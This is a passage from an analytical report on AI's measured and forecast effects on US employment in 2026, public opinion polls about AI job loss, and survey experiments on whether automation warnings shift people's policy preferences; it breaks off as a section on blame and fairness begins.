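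This weakens both Smyth's explanation and his optimism about AI. Young workers began to fall behind in 2023, so the tariffs of 2025 can't have started the trend.

There are still good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They describe the pattern as an early indicator, not a causal estimate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, who do less work that AI can do. This suggests a broader problem in the market for young workers, although AI could have added to it.

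Remote work is a rival explanation for the apparent effect of AI on hiring. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which that effect shrinks sharply, often to nothing detectable, once exposure to remote work is included. However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persisted when they controlled for remote work. The same review cites a study of résumés in which junior employment fell about 9%, relative to other firms, at companies that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, again because hiring slowed. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

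Smyth was right that journalists in mid-2025 had too little evidence for their strongest claims. His own claim that AI probably played no significant role now looks too strong, at least for young people in occupations exposed to AI.

### The wider labour market in late 2026

Smyth and the Stanford economists agree that AI has not caused economy-wide job losses. Total employment in the ADP sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) used government data up to early 2026 and found that existing workplaces in more exposed industries had not lost more jobs than others. This is consistent with the Stanford result, since an industry can hire fewer 23-year-olds while keeping its total workforce steady.

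The evidence from outside the United States is similar. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites OECD findings that youth employment rates fell between 2024 and 2026 but that language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

American hiring did weaken towards the end of 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by 178,000, and people who are not looking for work don't count as unemployed.

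Neither number provides much information about AI. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, job growth averaging 47,000 a month over three months was enough to keep unemployment from rising. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Journalists could have blamed AI for the bad month or quoted the 4% to dismiss the threat.

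### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes monthly counts of the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give, and the news regularly covers them. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *AI Layoffs Up 16-Fold in November* (2026) that employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. October's total was only about 1,300, and a few large announcements can produce such a jump. From January to November employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Over the same period, announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% to 692,510, as Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report*.

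The AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month. If Smyth's figure for ordinary layoffs is right, that is less than 1% of the people who lose their jobs in a typical month. The comparison is rough because announced cuts are plans and many employers never announce theirs.

Employers also have reason to exaggerate the role of AI. In Fortune (2026), the management professor Peter Cappelli advised people to read past the headline, because companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said, and he thought companies were telling investors what investors wanted to hear. Job cuts can also take years. Procter & Gamble's plan, which Blumenfeld lists among November's announcements, would reduce the company's product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

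The count can also be too low. A bank that cuts its graduate hiring from 200 a year to 120 has no layoffs to announce, and the Stanford data suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way. Layoff announcements are therefore poor evidence of AI's effect in either direction, though they are among the easiest events to report.

Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed out that a wider range of companies now give AI as the reason for layoffs. In November they included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI may now be changing work in businesses outside technology, or the explanation may have become fashionable there too.

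### What economists expect

*The New York Times* article that Smyth criticised put Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs alongside stories of graduates who were already struggling. Readers could easily take the forecast as an explanation for the graduates' difficulties. The main figures are easier to interpret when measurements are separated from predictions.

| Figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
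| US unemployment of 4% in November 2026 | Measured |
| 19% employment shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations, June 2026 | Measured, but AI's share of the cause is disputed |
| 142,393 job cuts blamed on AI, January to November 2026 | Employers' own explanation of their plans |
| Unemployment of 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid | Economists' forecast |
| Unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 | Amodei's forecast |

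Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* summarizes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists. Their overall forecast was unemployment of about 5%. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, they forecast only 6% in both 2030 and 2050. The article dates from May 2026, so the economists had not seen what AI systems could do by the end of that year. If progress since then has been closer to the survey's rapid scenario, the 6% forecast is more relevant.

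The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so a rate of 6% can accompany a large fall in employment. In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. That share is now 61.8%, and with unemployment at 4%, about 59% of adults have jobs. If participation fell to 50% and unemployment rose to 6%, only 47% would have jobs. The share of adults working would be a fifth lower than now, although unemployment would be lower than in many past recessions. An ageing population would account for part of the fall.

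According to Free Systems, the economists disagreed less about whether AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

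## Public concern about AI job loss and its place among political priorities

Most Americans are more pessimistic than the economists about AI's effect on jobs. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected it to increase the number (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

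### How many people are worried

Pew has asked about AI and jobs in 37 countries, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes widespread pessimism. Across the countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, and 25% were not sure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Only South Koreans and Australians, both at 76%, were more pessimistic than Americans. People in poorer countries worried less, and Nigerians were split almost evenly.

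Pew's question is about the whole country, and people can expect fewer jobs nationally without being personally worried. In June 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37% did not, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). Among Democrats, 61% were worried, compared with 47% of Republicans.

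Gallup asks workers only about their own jobs. In August 2026, 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The figure was 13% in 2017, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the same poll, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). In the 2026 poll, 34% of workers under 45 were worried, compared with 19% of older workers.

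Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, of whom perhaps 700 had jobs. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the seven-point rise is between four and five points. Worry almost certainly increased, but the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 11 points.

Even fewer expect to lose their jobs. In another Gallup poll, from early 2026, 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, as reported in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*.

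| What people expect or worry about | Pollster | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the country over 20 years | Pew, June 2026 | Adults | 71% |
| AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Adults | 53% |
| Technology could make their own job obsolete | Gallup, August 2026 | Workers | 27% |
| AI or automation is likely to eliminate their own job within five years | Gallup, early 2026 | Employees | 18% |

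A journalist could use any of these numbers in a headline about fear of AI job loss. Question wording matters just as much in polls about AI in general. When YouGov (2026) let people pick several words for how they felt about advances in AI, 47% picked "concerned". In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were concerned about the growing use of AI.

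On balance, Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. In October 2026 the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of opinion about AI, based on more than 7,300 online responses. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports a first reading of 41.8 out of 100, which is on the negative side. The pollsters score each component by subtracting negative responses from positive ones, which gave +10 for faster economic growth and −30.4 for creating more jobs.

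### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

In a Gallup poll before the November 2026 midterm elections, the issues that mattered most to voters were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, and AI was not in the top three (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Earlier polls put AI much lower. In January 2026, David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose, found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue but was still outside the top 20, according to Free Systems. Pollsters told Free Systems that it had not risen much by May. In April, Fox News asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words. Fox classed only 1% of answers as "Other" and gave AI no category of its own, so at most 1% of respondents can have named it.

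That count may miss some people, since someone who answers "jobs" because she is afraid of AI is probably counted under jobs or the economy. Still, if many voters thought of AI as a political issue in its own right, more of them would have named it.

Pew's main list of national problems doesn't include AI, so it offers only limited evidence of how the public ranks AI job loss. In April 2026, Pew had 5,103 adults rate each of 13 problems, and the closest to AI job loss was unemployment. Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, report that 36% called unemployment a very big problem, up from 25% in early 2025. Unemployment still tied for last with domestic terrorism, far behind health care costs (73%) and inflation (66%).

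Much of that 11-point rise probably reflects Democrats' opinion of Donald Trump rather than the effects of AI. The share rose from 27% to 47% among Democrats but only from 21% to 25% among Republicans, and Democrats also became more worried about every other economic problem on the list after Trump returned to office.

All these polls predate the election, November's weak jobs figures, and the jump in layoffs that employers blamed on AI. AI may rank higher now.

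### Why concern has not become a priority

One reason voters rank AI job loss below other issues is that they fear for society more than for themselves. A worker can correctly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and also expect to keep her own, since if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would keep theirs. A voter who expects only other people to lose their jobs has less reason to put AI ahead of her own rent.

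The format of the question also affects how high an issue ranks. A question about the most important problem allows one answer, so an issue that every voter ranked second would score 0%. Pew's survey asks people to rate each problem separately, so several can score highly at once. In that survey, 74% called money in politics a very big problem and 73% said the same of health care costs. If Pew added AI job loss to its list, the issue might well score higher than unemployment and still get almost no mentions in response to Fox's question.

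Finally, people already pay medical bills and high prices, while Pew's question about AI and jobs covers the next 20 years. Free Systems thinks this is the main reason AI ranks low, since AI has not yet affected most voters' job prospects. The article predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. A two-point rise from November's 4% would bring unemployment to 6%, the rate economists forecast for 2030 if AI progresses rapidly.

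The author calls the two-point threshold arbitrary. The unemployment rate may also be the wrong measure, because it excludes graduates who give up looking for work, so voters could become angry while the rate hardly moves.

Concern could also spread beyond the people who lose work. Free Systems cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. An accountant with a secure job may change her mind about AI when her friends' children can't find work. In an August 2026 poll of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab, which Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Their votes will depend on what they believe, even if some are wrong that AI was the cause.

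### Whether news coverage causes the concern

If agenda-setting works as McCombs and Shaw thought, years of heavy AI coverage should have made AI a more important issue to the public. Its importance did rise in Blue Rose's survey, but from such a low base that hardly anyone ranks it first. This counts against a strong effect, though not decisively. Agenda-setting depends on how much attention an issue gets compared with others, and in 2026 AI was competing with a war and high prices. Before ChatGPT, very little of the AI coverage in leading newspapers was about mass job loss, and nobody has published a comparable count for 2026.

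A proper test would need monthly figures for three things: the number of news items about AI and jobs, the share of people who consider it an important issue, and conditions such as layoffs and AI use at work. A simple version of the test is

Iₜ = a + b·Iₜ₋₁ + c·Cₜ₋₁ + d·Xₜ₋₁ + error

where I is importance, C is coverage, X stands for the real-world conditions, and t is the month. Agenda-setting predicts that c is positive, meaning that heavier coverage in one month goes with greater importance in the next, even after allowing for how important the issue already was and for what was happening in the labour market. Researchers would also have to run the test in reverse, with importance predicting coverage, because editors may be following their readers.

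Existing data are far from adequate for tracking public concern about AI. Pew's longest series on AI has six annual readings. Pollsters ask open-ended questions about the most important problem more often, but an issue that 1% of people name is very hard to track. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% with 80% power would take about 7,750 respondents in each poll, several times the usual number.

Pew asks adults each year how they feel about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed flat, but the age groups moved in different directions.

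| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over between 2022 and 2023. Most of them are retired and so can't have become more concerned through using AI at work. Plausible causes include news coverage, trying ChatGPT, and hearing about it from family.

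Pew's surveys show that concern about AI has risen by 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. National news coverage that affected everyone equally would not produce this split. Labour market changes fit it better, since young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. But young people also get their news from different sources than older people, and Pew's question covers every use of AI, including at school, not only jobs.

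The share of workers who told Gallup they feared obsolescence also jumped early, from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. In Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), Gallup's Lydia Saad called the arrival of ChatGPT the "obvious catalyst". Gallup found that workers were no more worried about their basic job and income security than two years before, so a general fear of losing work does not explain the jump. ChatGPT was both a product that people could try and a major news story, so the timing of the jump doesn't establish whether the product or the coverage frightened them.

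Experience at work is a strong alternative to news coverage as an explanation for the recent rise in concern about AI job loss. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, used four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Good management seemed to prevent this added fear. In the early-2026 poll, 23% of employees whose organisation had adopted AI thought their job was likely to disappear, compared with 18% of all employees.

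These comparisons suggest that some workers have learned about the threat from using AI themselves rather than from a newspaper. They don't prove that using AI causes fear. Programmers and customer-service staff use AI a lot because it can do much of their work, so they would have reason to worry even if they never used it.

Layoffs are another possible source of public concern, though their effect is hard to separate from that of media coverage. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in a single day in April 2026 and that both gave AI investment as the reason. That is about one job for every 7,400 people in the American labour force. Almost everyone else who knew about the cuts learned of them through the media or from someone who had.

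The best evidence linking ordinary news use to attitudes over time comes from Brewer and colleagues, who surveyed the same people more than once and found that following technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. They measured support for AI rather than how important people considered the issue, so their study does not test agenda-setting.

### An experiment with mock news articles

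In a 2025 study in *Science Communication*, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested whether articles about AI change opinions. They surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 read nothing else before answering the questions, while 829 people also read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits and 877 read one of similar length on its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, participants read either that AI gave pupils personalised lessons or that pupils might stop learning to write.

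People answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |

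The negative article had twice the effect on expectations that the positive one had. A shift of 0.80 is considerable for one short article, since the scale spans only six points. The figures in the second and third rows are identical, as are the p-values in the paper's text, which may be a copying error.

The first row combines jobs with four other subjects, so it doesn't show how much the negative article changed people's expectations about jobs. The two articles also contained different information, so comparing them tests persuasion as much as framing. Palm and her colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any single frame.

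A more serious problem is that the study excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule removed nobody from it, which may partly explain why it was so much larger. If people who skim articles view AI differently from those who don't, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. The remaining readers were also more attentive than a typical newspaper audience.

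Much shorter messages had far less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues gave people one sentence describing AI as either a force for social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% with no sentence. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. Someone who only glances at a headline about AI probably responds more like these participants than like those who read 400 words.

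Neither experiment measured how important people thought AI was compared with other issues. But Palm and her colleagues found that the negative article increased support for federal regulation, so a warning about AI can affect policy views, at least for a few minutes, even if AI remains a low priority.

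## Whether warnings of job loss change the policies people want

Palm and her colleagues asked about regulating AI in general. Governments that expect job losses can also pay benefits, fund retraining, tax machines or slow their adoption. People who learn that their jobs may disappear have a reason to want at least one of these policies, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do want them.

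Americans often blame immigration and trade for lost jobs, although automation was likely to eliminate far more jobs. In early tests reported in 2019, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, gave people information about automation to see whether they would become less hostile to immigration and trade and more supportive of retraining. She found neither effect, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

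Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) note in *Rage Against the Machine* that Zhang's warnings, both general and job-specific, changed people's beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted.

Zhang published the paper in 2022 with a subtitle stating that the threat of automation "Does Not Change Policy Preferences". In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) more cautiously call the same evidence inconclusive. Zhang's next experiment shows why their caution is reasonable.

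### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024 Zhang and Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, surveyed 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and said how much they supported policies such as a basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

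In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the three policies. This result conflicts with psychology's construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a nearer date should feel more threatening. Pooled together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but had the same policy preferences.

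UC Merced's press office titled its summary of the experiment *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The title misdescribes the experiment, which measured how much reading a forecast changed people's worry, not how worried they already were. People who read a forecast worried more.

The most distant date, 2060, was the only one that significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. A nurse reading in March 2024 that AI might replace her by 2026 could look around her ward and dismiss the text, but 2060 was far enough away to be believable. People who doubted the 2026 date have been right about jobs so far, although AI can do far more now than it could then.

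The 2060 result may also be due to chance. With about 610 people per group, an effect had to reach about 5.6 percentage points to be significant. If the 2060 text raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 text raised it by 4, only the 2060 effect would be significant, even though the 2-point gap between them could easily be chance. Menon and Zhang didn't measure how credible people found the forecasts, so their explanation is a reasonable guess.

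The groups were also too small for the null results on policy to rule out small effects. Comparing one group with another could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more. Comparing all 1,830 people who read a forecast with the 610 who did not lowers this to about 6.5 points. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a text that raised support for a basic income from 50% to 60%, but it could easily have missed a rise of 3 points, which can be enough to give a policy a majority.

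Effects on policy are also likely to be smaller than effects on worry, because they partly depend on them. Suppose a text raises worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra worry raises support for a basic income by 0.3. The text would then raise support by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 17,400

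No experiment on automation has come near that. Menon and Zhang's results are therefore good evidence that telling people when to expect job losses does not greatly change the policies they want, but weak evidence that it has no effect.

People who warn of job loss have little evidence that setting a deadline, such as Amodei's one to five years, makes the public more willing to prepare.

### Workers who learn the risk to their own occupation

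Golin and Rauh made the warning about workers' own jobs. They asked 4,284 American workers for the percentage chance that automation, robots and AI would cost them their job, or prevent them from finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of workers put their risk above 50%. Among the top tenth of earners, the average was nearly 50% for those under 40 and less than 30% for older workers.

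Golin and Rauh then randomly assigned half of the workers to see a risk figure for their own occupation. They told some that it came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it reflected the views of people like them in similar jobs. Both descriptions referred to the same data, the average guess of workers in each occupation in a May 2020 survey, which Oxford economists had analysed. Golin and Rauh used the figures only to change what people believed, and did not defend them as forecasts.

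Workers for whom the figure was higher than they had guessed wanted higher income taxes, a larger basic income and more government-funded retraining for adults. They were also more likely to place themselves on the left and to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation themselves. They became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. Workers for whom the figure was lower than they had guessed became less supportive of government-funded retraining.

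Some of these effects are large. Workers who saw a risk figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess raised their preferred average tax rate by 4 percentage points and roughly doubled their preferred basic income (a rise of 77 log points, or a factor of about 2.2). But few workers can have seen a gap that large. Even in the occupations where people worried most, such as food preparation and transport, the average guess was just under one half. A gap of 50 points would generally require a worker who thought she was at almost no risk and an occupation with an unusually high figure.

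The experiment also shows that comparing fearful and unfearful people can be misleading. In the control group, workers who saw no risk of losing their job wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing it wanted about a third, a gap of more than 18 points. If fear caused the whole gap, and workers fully believed the figure they were shown, a figure 50 to 100 points worse than expected should raise the preferred rate by about 9 to 18 points, but the rate rose by only 4. Many workers probably moved only part of the way towards the figure they saw, but fearful workers may also have favoured higher taxes for other reasons, such as having lower incomes.

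Golin and Rauh found effects on the policies people want, while Zhang, who also gave people job-specific information, did not. Sample size may be one reason, since two groups of 2,142 can detect a difference of about 4.3 points. Another may be that Golin and Rauh first asked for each worker's own estimate, so they could account for what people already expected. A figure of 40% alarms someone who expected 10% and comforts someone who expected 80%. If their reactions cancel out, the average effect is close to zero even though both people changed their minds.

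### Good news about jobs

Melanie Arntz, who had helped produce the estimate that 9% of jobs were automatable, tested whether research findings could calm people. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work in February and March 2019. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, and about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment. Roughly 90% expected unequal effects, with low-skilled workers suffering most.

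One group read that new technology can create as many jobs as it destroys, and that a study of industrial robots in several countries had found no net effect on employment. Another group read that the same study had found a fall in low-skilled workers' share of employment. This second text, about inequality, had very little effect, probably because nearly everyone already believed what it said.

The reassuring text reduced concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. This is a modest change, enough to move a person with median concern down to about the 44th percentile. The effect persisted when Arntz and her colleagues surveyed people again.

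The effect on the policies people wanted depended on their earlier beliefs. Optimists about technology wanted less government intervention after hearing the good news. People with neutral views wanted somewhat more, although their response was weaker. Pessimists' demand for intervention did not change, even though their fear of unemployment fell the most. Arntz and her colleagues concluded that information campaigns were unlikely to change policy demand in any clear direction.

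The results for neutral people need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Each of the survey's four groups contained about 1,290 people. If each group were split evenly among optimists, neutral people and pessimists, each comparison would involve about 430 people per side, fewer than in Menon and Zhang's experiment. The result for pessimists is easier to accept because it matches Zhang's finding that people changed their beliefs about jobs but not their views on policy.

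Correcting exaggerated news stories about robots could therefore hinder preparation, because some readers might worry less and then see less need for a safety net. Arntz and her colleagues cited research on industrial robots, and they ran their survey almost four years before ChatGPT was released. A similar text today would have to mention the shortfall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI.

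### Slowing technology or compensating workers

Much of this research assumes that workers who fear losing their jobs to automation will want compensation, such as unemployment benefits. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) considers another reaction, that they will want automation itself slowed or stopped. Governments can slow it by taxing machines that replace people or by requiring workers' approval before a company installs them.

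Gallego and her colleagues tested this in Spain with a priming experiment, which prompts people to think about a subject just before asking their opinion, without necessarily telling them anything new. They prompted one group to think about technological change at work, and others to think about different worries about jobs or nothing in particular. Most Spaniards in the survey thought technology at work had good effects, and few wanted to slow it down. People who were concerned about technology were more likely to support slowing it, but the researchers found little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

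This matters for political readiness because the two kinds of policy prepare a country for different things. A law that delays self-checkout machines for five years protects cashiers during that time, but it provides nothing for a cashier who loses her job in the sixth year. Public support for delay might still help a government that wants time to build something better, but it would help less if politicians offered delay as a complete answer.

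### Half an hour with ChatGPT

People can also learn what AI can do by using it, rather than by reading a warning. Haslberger and colleagues tested what people conclude from that experience. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes.

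Before the study, the researchers registered predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs, more hostile to AI and more in favour of generous social policies. People who had used ChatGPT saw no greater risk of losing their job to technology, or to someone better at using it. They thought better of AI, were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity and were less likely to want the government to limit it. As predicted, they supported more progressive social policies, and they also placed themselves further to the left.

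Haslberger and colleagues attribute this to concern for other people. A user who finds ChatGPT helpful may expect to benefit from it, realise that others will not, and want the government to help those people. They had not preregistered this explanation, and they based it on a pattern they had not fully expected. The experiment shows that using ChatGPT changed people's politics, but not why. Participants had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023, when most people in Britain had never used it, so they were unusually likely to be comfortable with it.

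The results seem to conflict with the Gallup data, in which frequent users were the most afraid of losing their jobs. But the Gallup workers had used AI in their own jobs for months, whereas the British participants spent half an hour on tasks that might have had nothing to do with theirs. The technology has also changed. The ChatGPT of July 2023 helped with an email, while a current AI agent can finish a day's programming by itself, and someone who watched that might feel less helped by it. The British experiment can't show whether people react differently to seeing what AI can do and to being helped by it, because participants saw a demonstration of AI and got help with their tasks at the same time.

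The experiments don't agree on which remedy people turn to:

| Experiment | Taxes, benefits and basic income | Limits on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang: dated forecasts | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Golin and Rauh: figure for own occupation | More support after bad news | No result |
| Gallego and colleagues: prompt about technology at work | Little evidence of change | More support for slowing it |
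| Haslberger and colleagues: use of ChatGPT | More support for progressive social policy | Less support for limits on AI |

The studies in the table differ in country, date and questions asked, so the table can't show why their results disagree. But the results make it hard to defend any simple claim that fear of automation makes people want a bigger welfare state or a ban on the machines.

### What a basic income would not replace

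A warning of job loss may not create demand for a basic income, partly because people would lose more than income. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs compared people who already differed and did not run an experiment, so the study can't establish what causes policy views. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that also supported the survey.

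Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. A third valued the work itself, 23% the company of other people, 17% status and 26% pay and benefits. The proportions were similar for high and low earners. Most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120% of it. The median worker who valued the work itself wanted 80% of current pay to quit, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for money and 60% for those who cared about status. More than half of the status group would look for another job or start a business, so they may have seen the payment as a way to change careers.

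Basic income proposals usually offer much less than that. A payment of $1,000 a month would replace a fifth of a $60,000 salary. An office worker may accept that AI will take her job and still see such a payment as a poor answer.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would accept slightly less money to leave them, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may have thought their jobs were worth less, or pessimists may both expect automation and ask for less, and Jacobs acknowledges that the data don't show which. People who worked for money were the most in favour of redistribution. Those who worked for other reasons showed the sharpest rise in political pessimism when they expected AI to damage their industry, including a stronger sense that the system was "rigged". A government could therefore pass the redistribution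 that economists recommend and still face angry voters who had lost jobs they liked.

### Why warnings change so little

The simplest explanation is that people have heard the warning before. This fits the experiment by Arntz and her colleagues, in which a text that repeated common beliefs had almost no effect and one that contradicted them reduced fear. It fits Palm's mock articles less well, since the negative article had the larger effect. Familiarity is probably a stronger obstacle now than when those experiments were run, because most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But familiarity can't explain why people who did change their beliefs still wanted the same policies.

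People may also believe that automation threatens other workers but not themselves, as the polls suggest. *Substance or Spectacle*, an analysis of Pew data, found that nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only about one in three were concerned about its effect on themselves. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's view of the total risk, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh's own results also fit this explanation, because they gave people information about their own jobs and did find effects.

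In the British experiment, people saw no greater risk to themselves but still moved left, so personal fear can't be necessary for a change in policy views.

A third possibility is that people don't believe forecasts. Menon and Zhang's 2060 result suggests this, and Golin and Rauh found a slightly greater effect on redistribution when they attributed the figure to similar workers rather than experts. But in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) found that people in the United States and Japan revised their beliefs after seeing estimates of how many jobs generative AI would replace, so they didn't entirely distrust such numbers. Disbelief may explain why extreme or very near forecasts have weak effects, but like familiarity, it doesn't explain the gap between people's beliefs and the policies they want.

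That gap is easiest to explain if people's policy preferences are stable. People form their opinions of taxes and benefits over years of family, work and party loyalty, so one paragraph about AI may do little to change them. A conservative who learns that automation threatens her job can conclude that the government should cut taxes on new businesses, and a socialist can conclude that it should tax robots. Both can accept the warning without changing sides. Zhang similarly suggested that hostility to immigrants might come from feeling threatened by outsiders, in which case showing people that machines eliminate more jobs than immigration does would not reduce it.

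Stable opinions best explain the results as a whole, though Golin and Rauh showed that a specific, personal and unexpected figure changed people's views on taxes and basic income. Opinions about AI may also be less settled than opinions about taxes, because AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Voters who have no party line to follow on limiting AI could be easier to persuade about that than about unemployment benefits.

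Most of these messages gave the size or date of a threat but included little about who caused it or whether it was fair. Magistro, Borwein and Lee-Whiting, among others, have varied information relevant to fairness. All the warning experiments described here also took place by March 2024, before American employers blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in a year. People may respond differently to a forecast after their own company has stopped hiring graduates.

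## How blame and fairness shape the policies people want

A forecast that AI will take a certain number of jobs leaves out who is responsible and who gains. Reporters and politicians usually supply those details. In some experiments, people wanted different remedies when those details changed, even though the job losses stayed the same.

### One factory closure told three ways

Suppose a company closes its dishwasher-pump factory in Ohio, dismisses 400 workers and moves production to a plant in Tennessee, where new robots allow 150 people to make the same number of pumps. The company has been losing customers to a cheaper Chinese rival but is still profitable, and it raises its dividend a month after the closure. A reporter with 200 words can't include all of this and could honestly write any of three stories.

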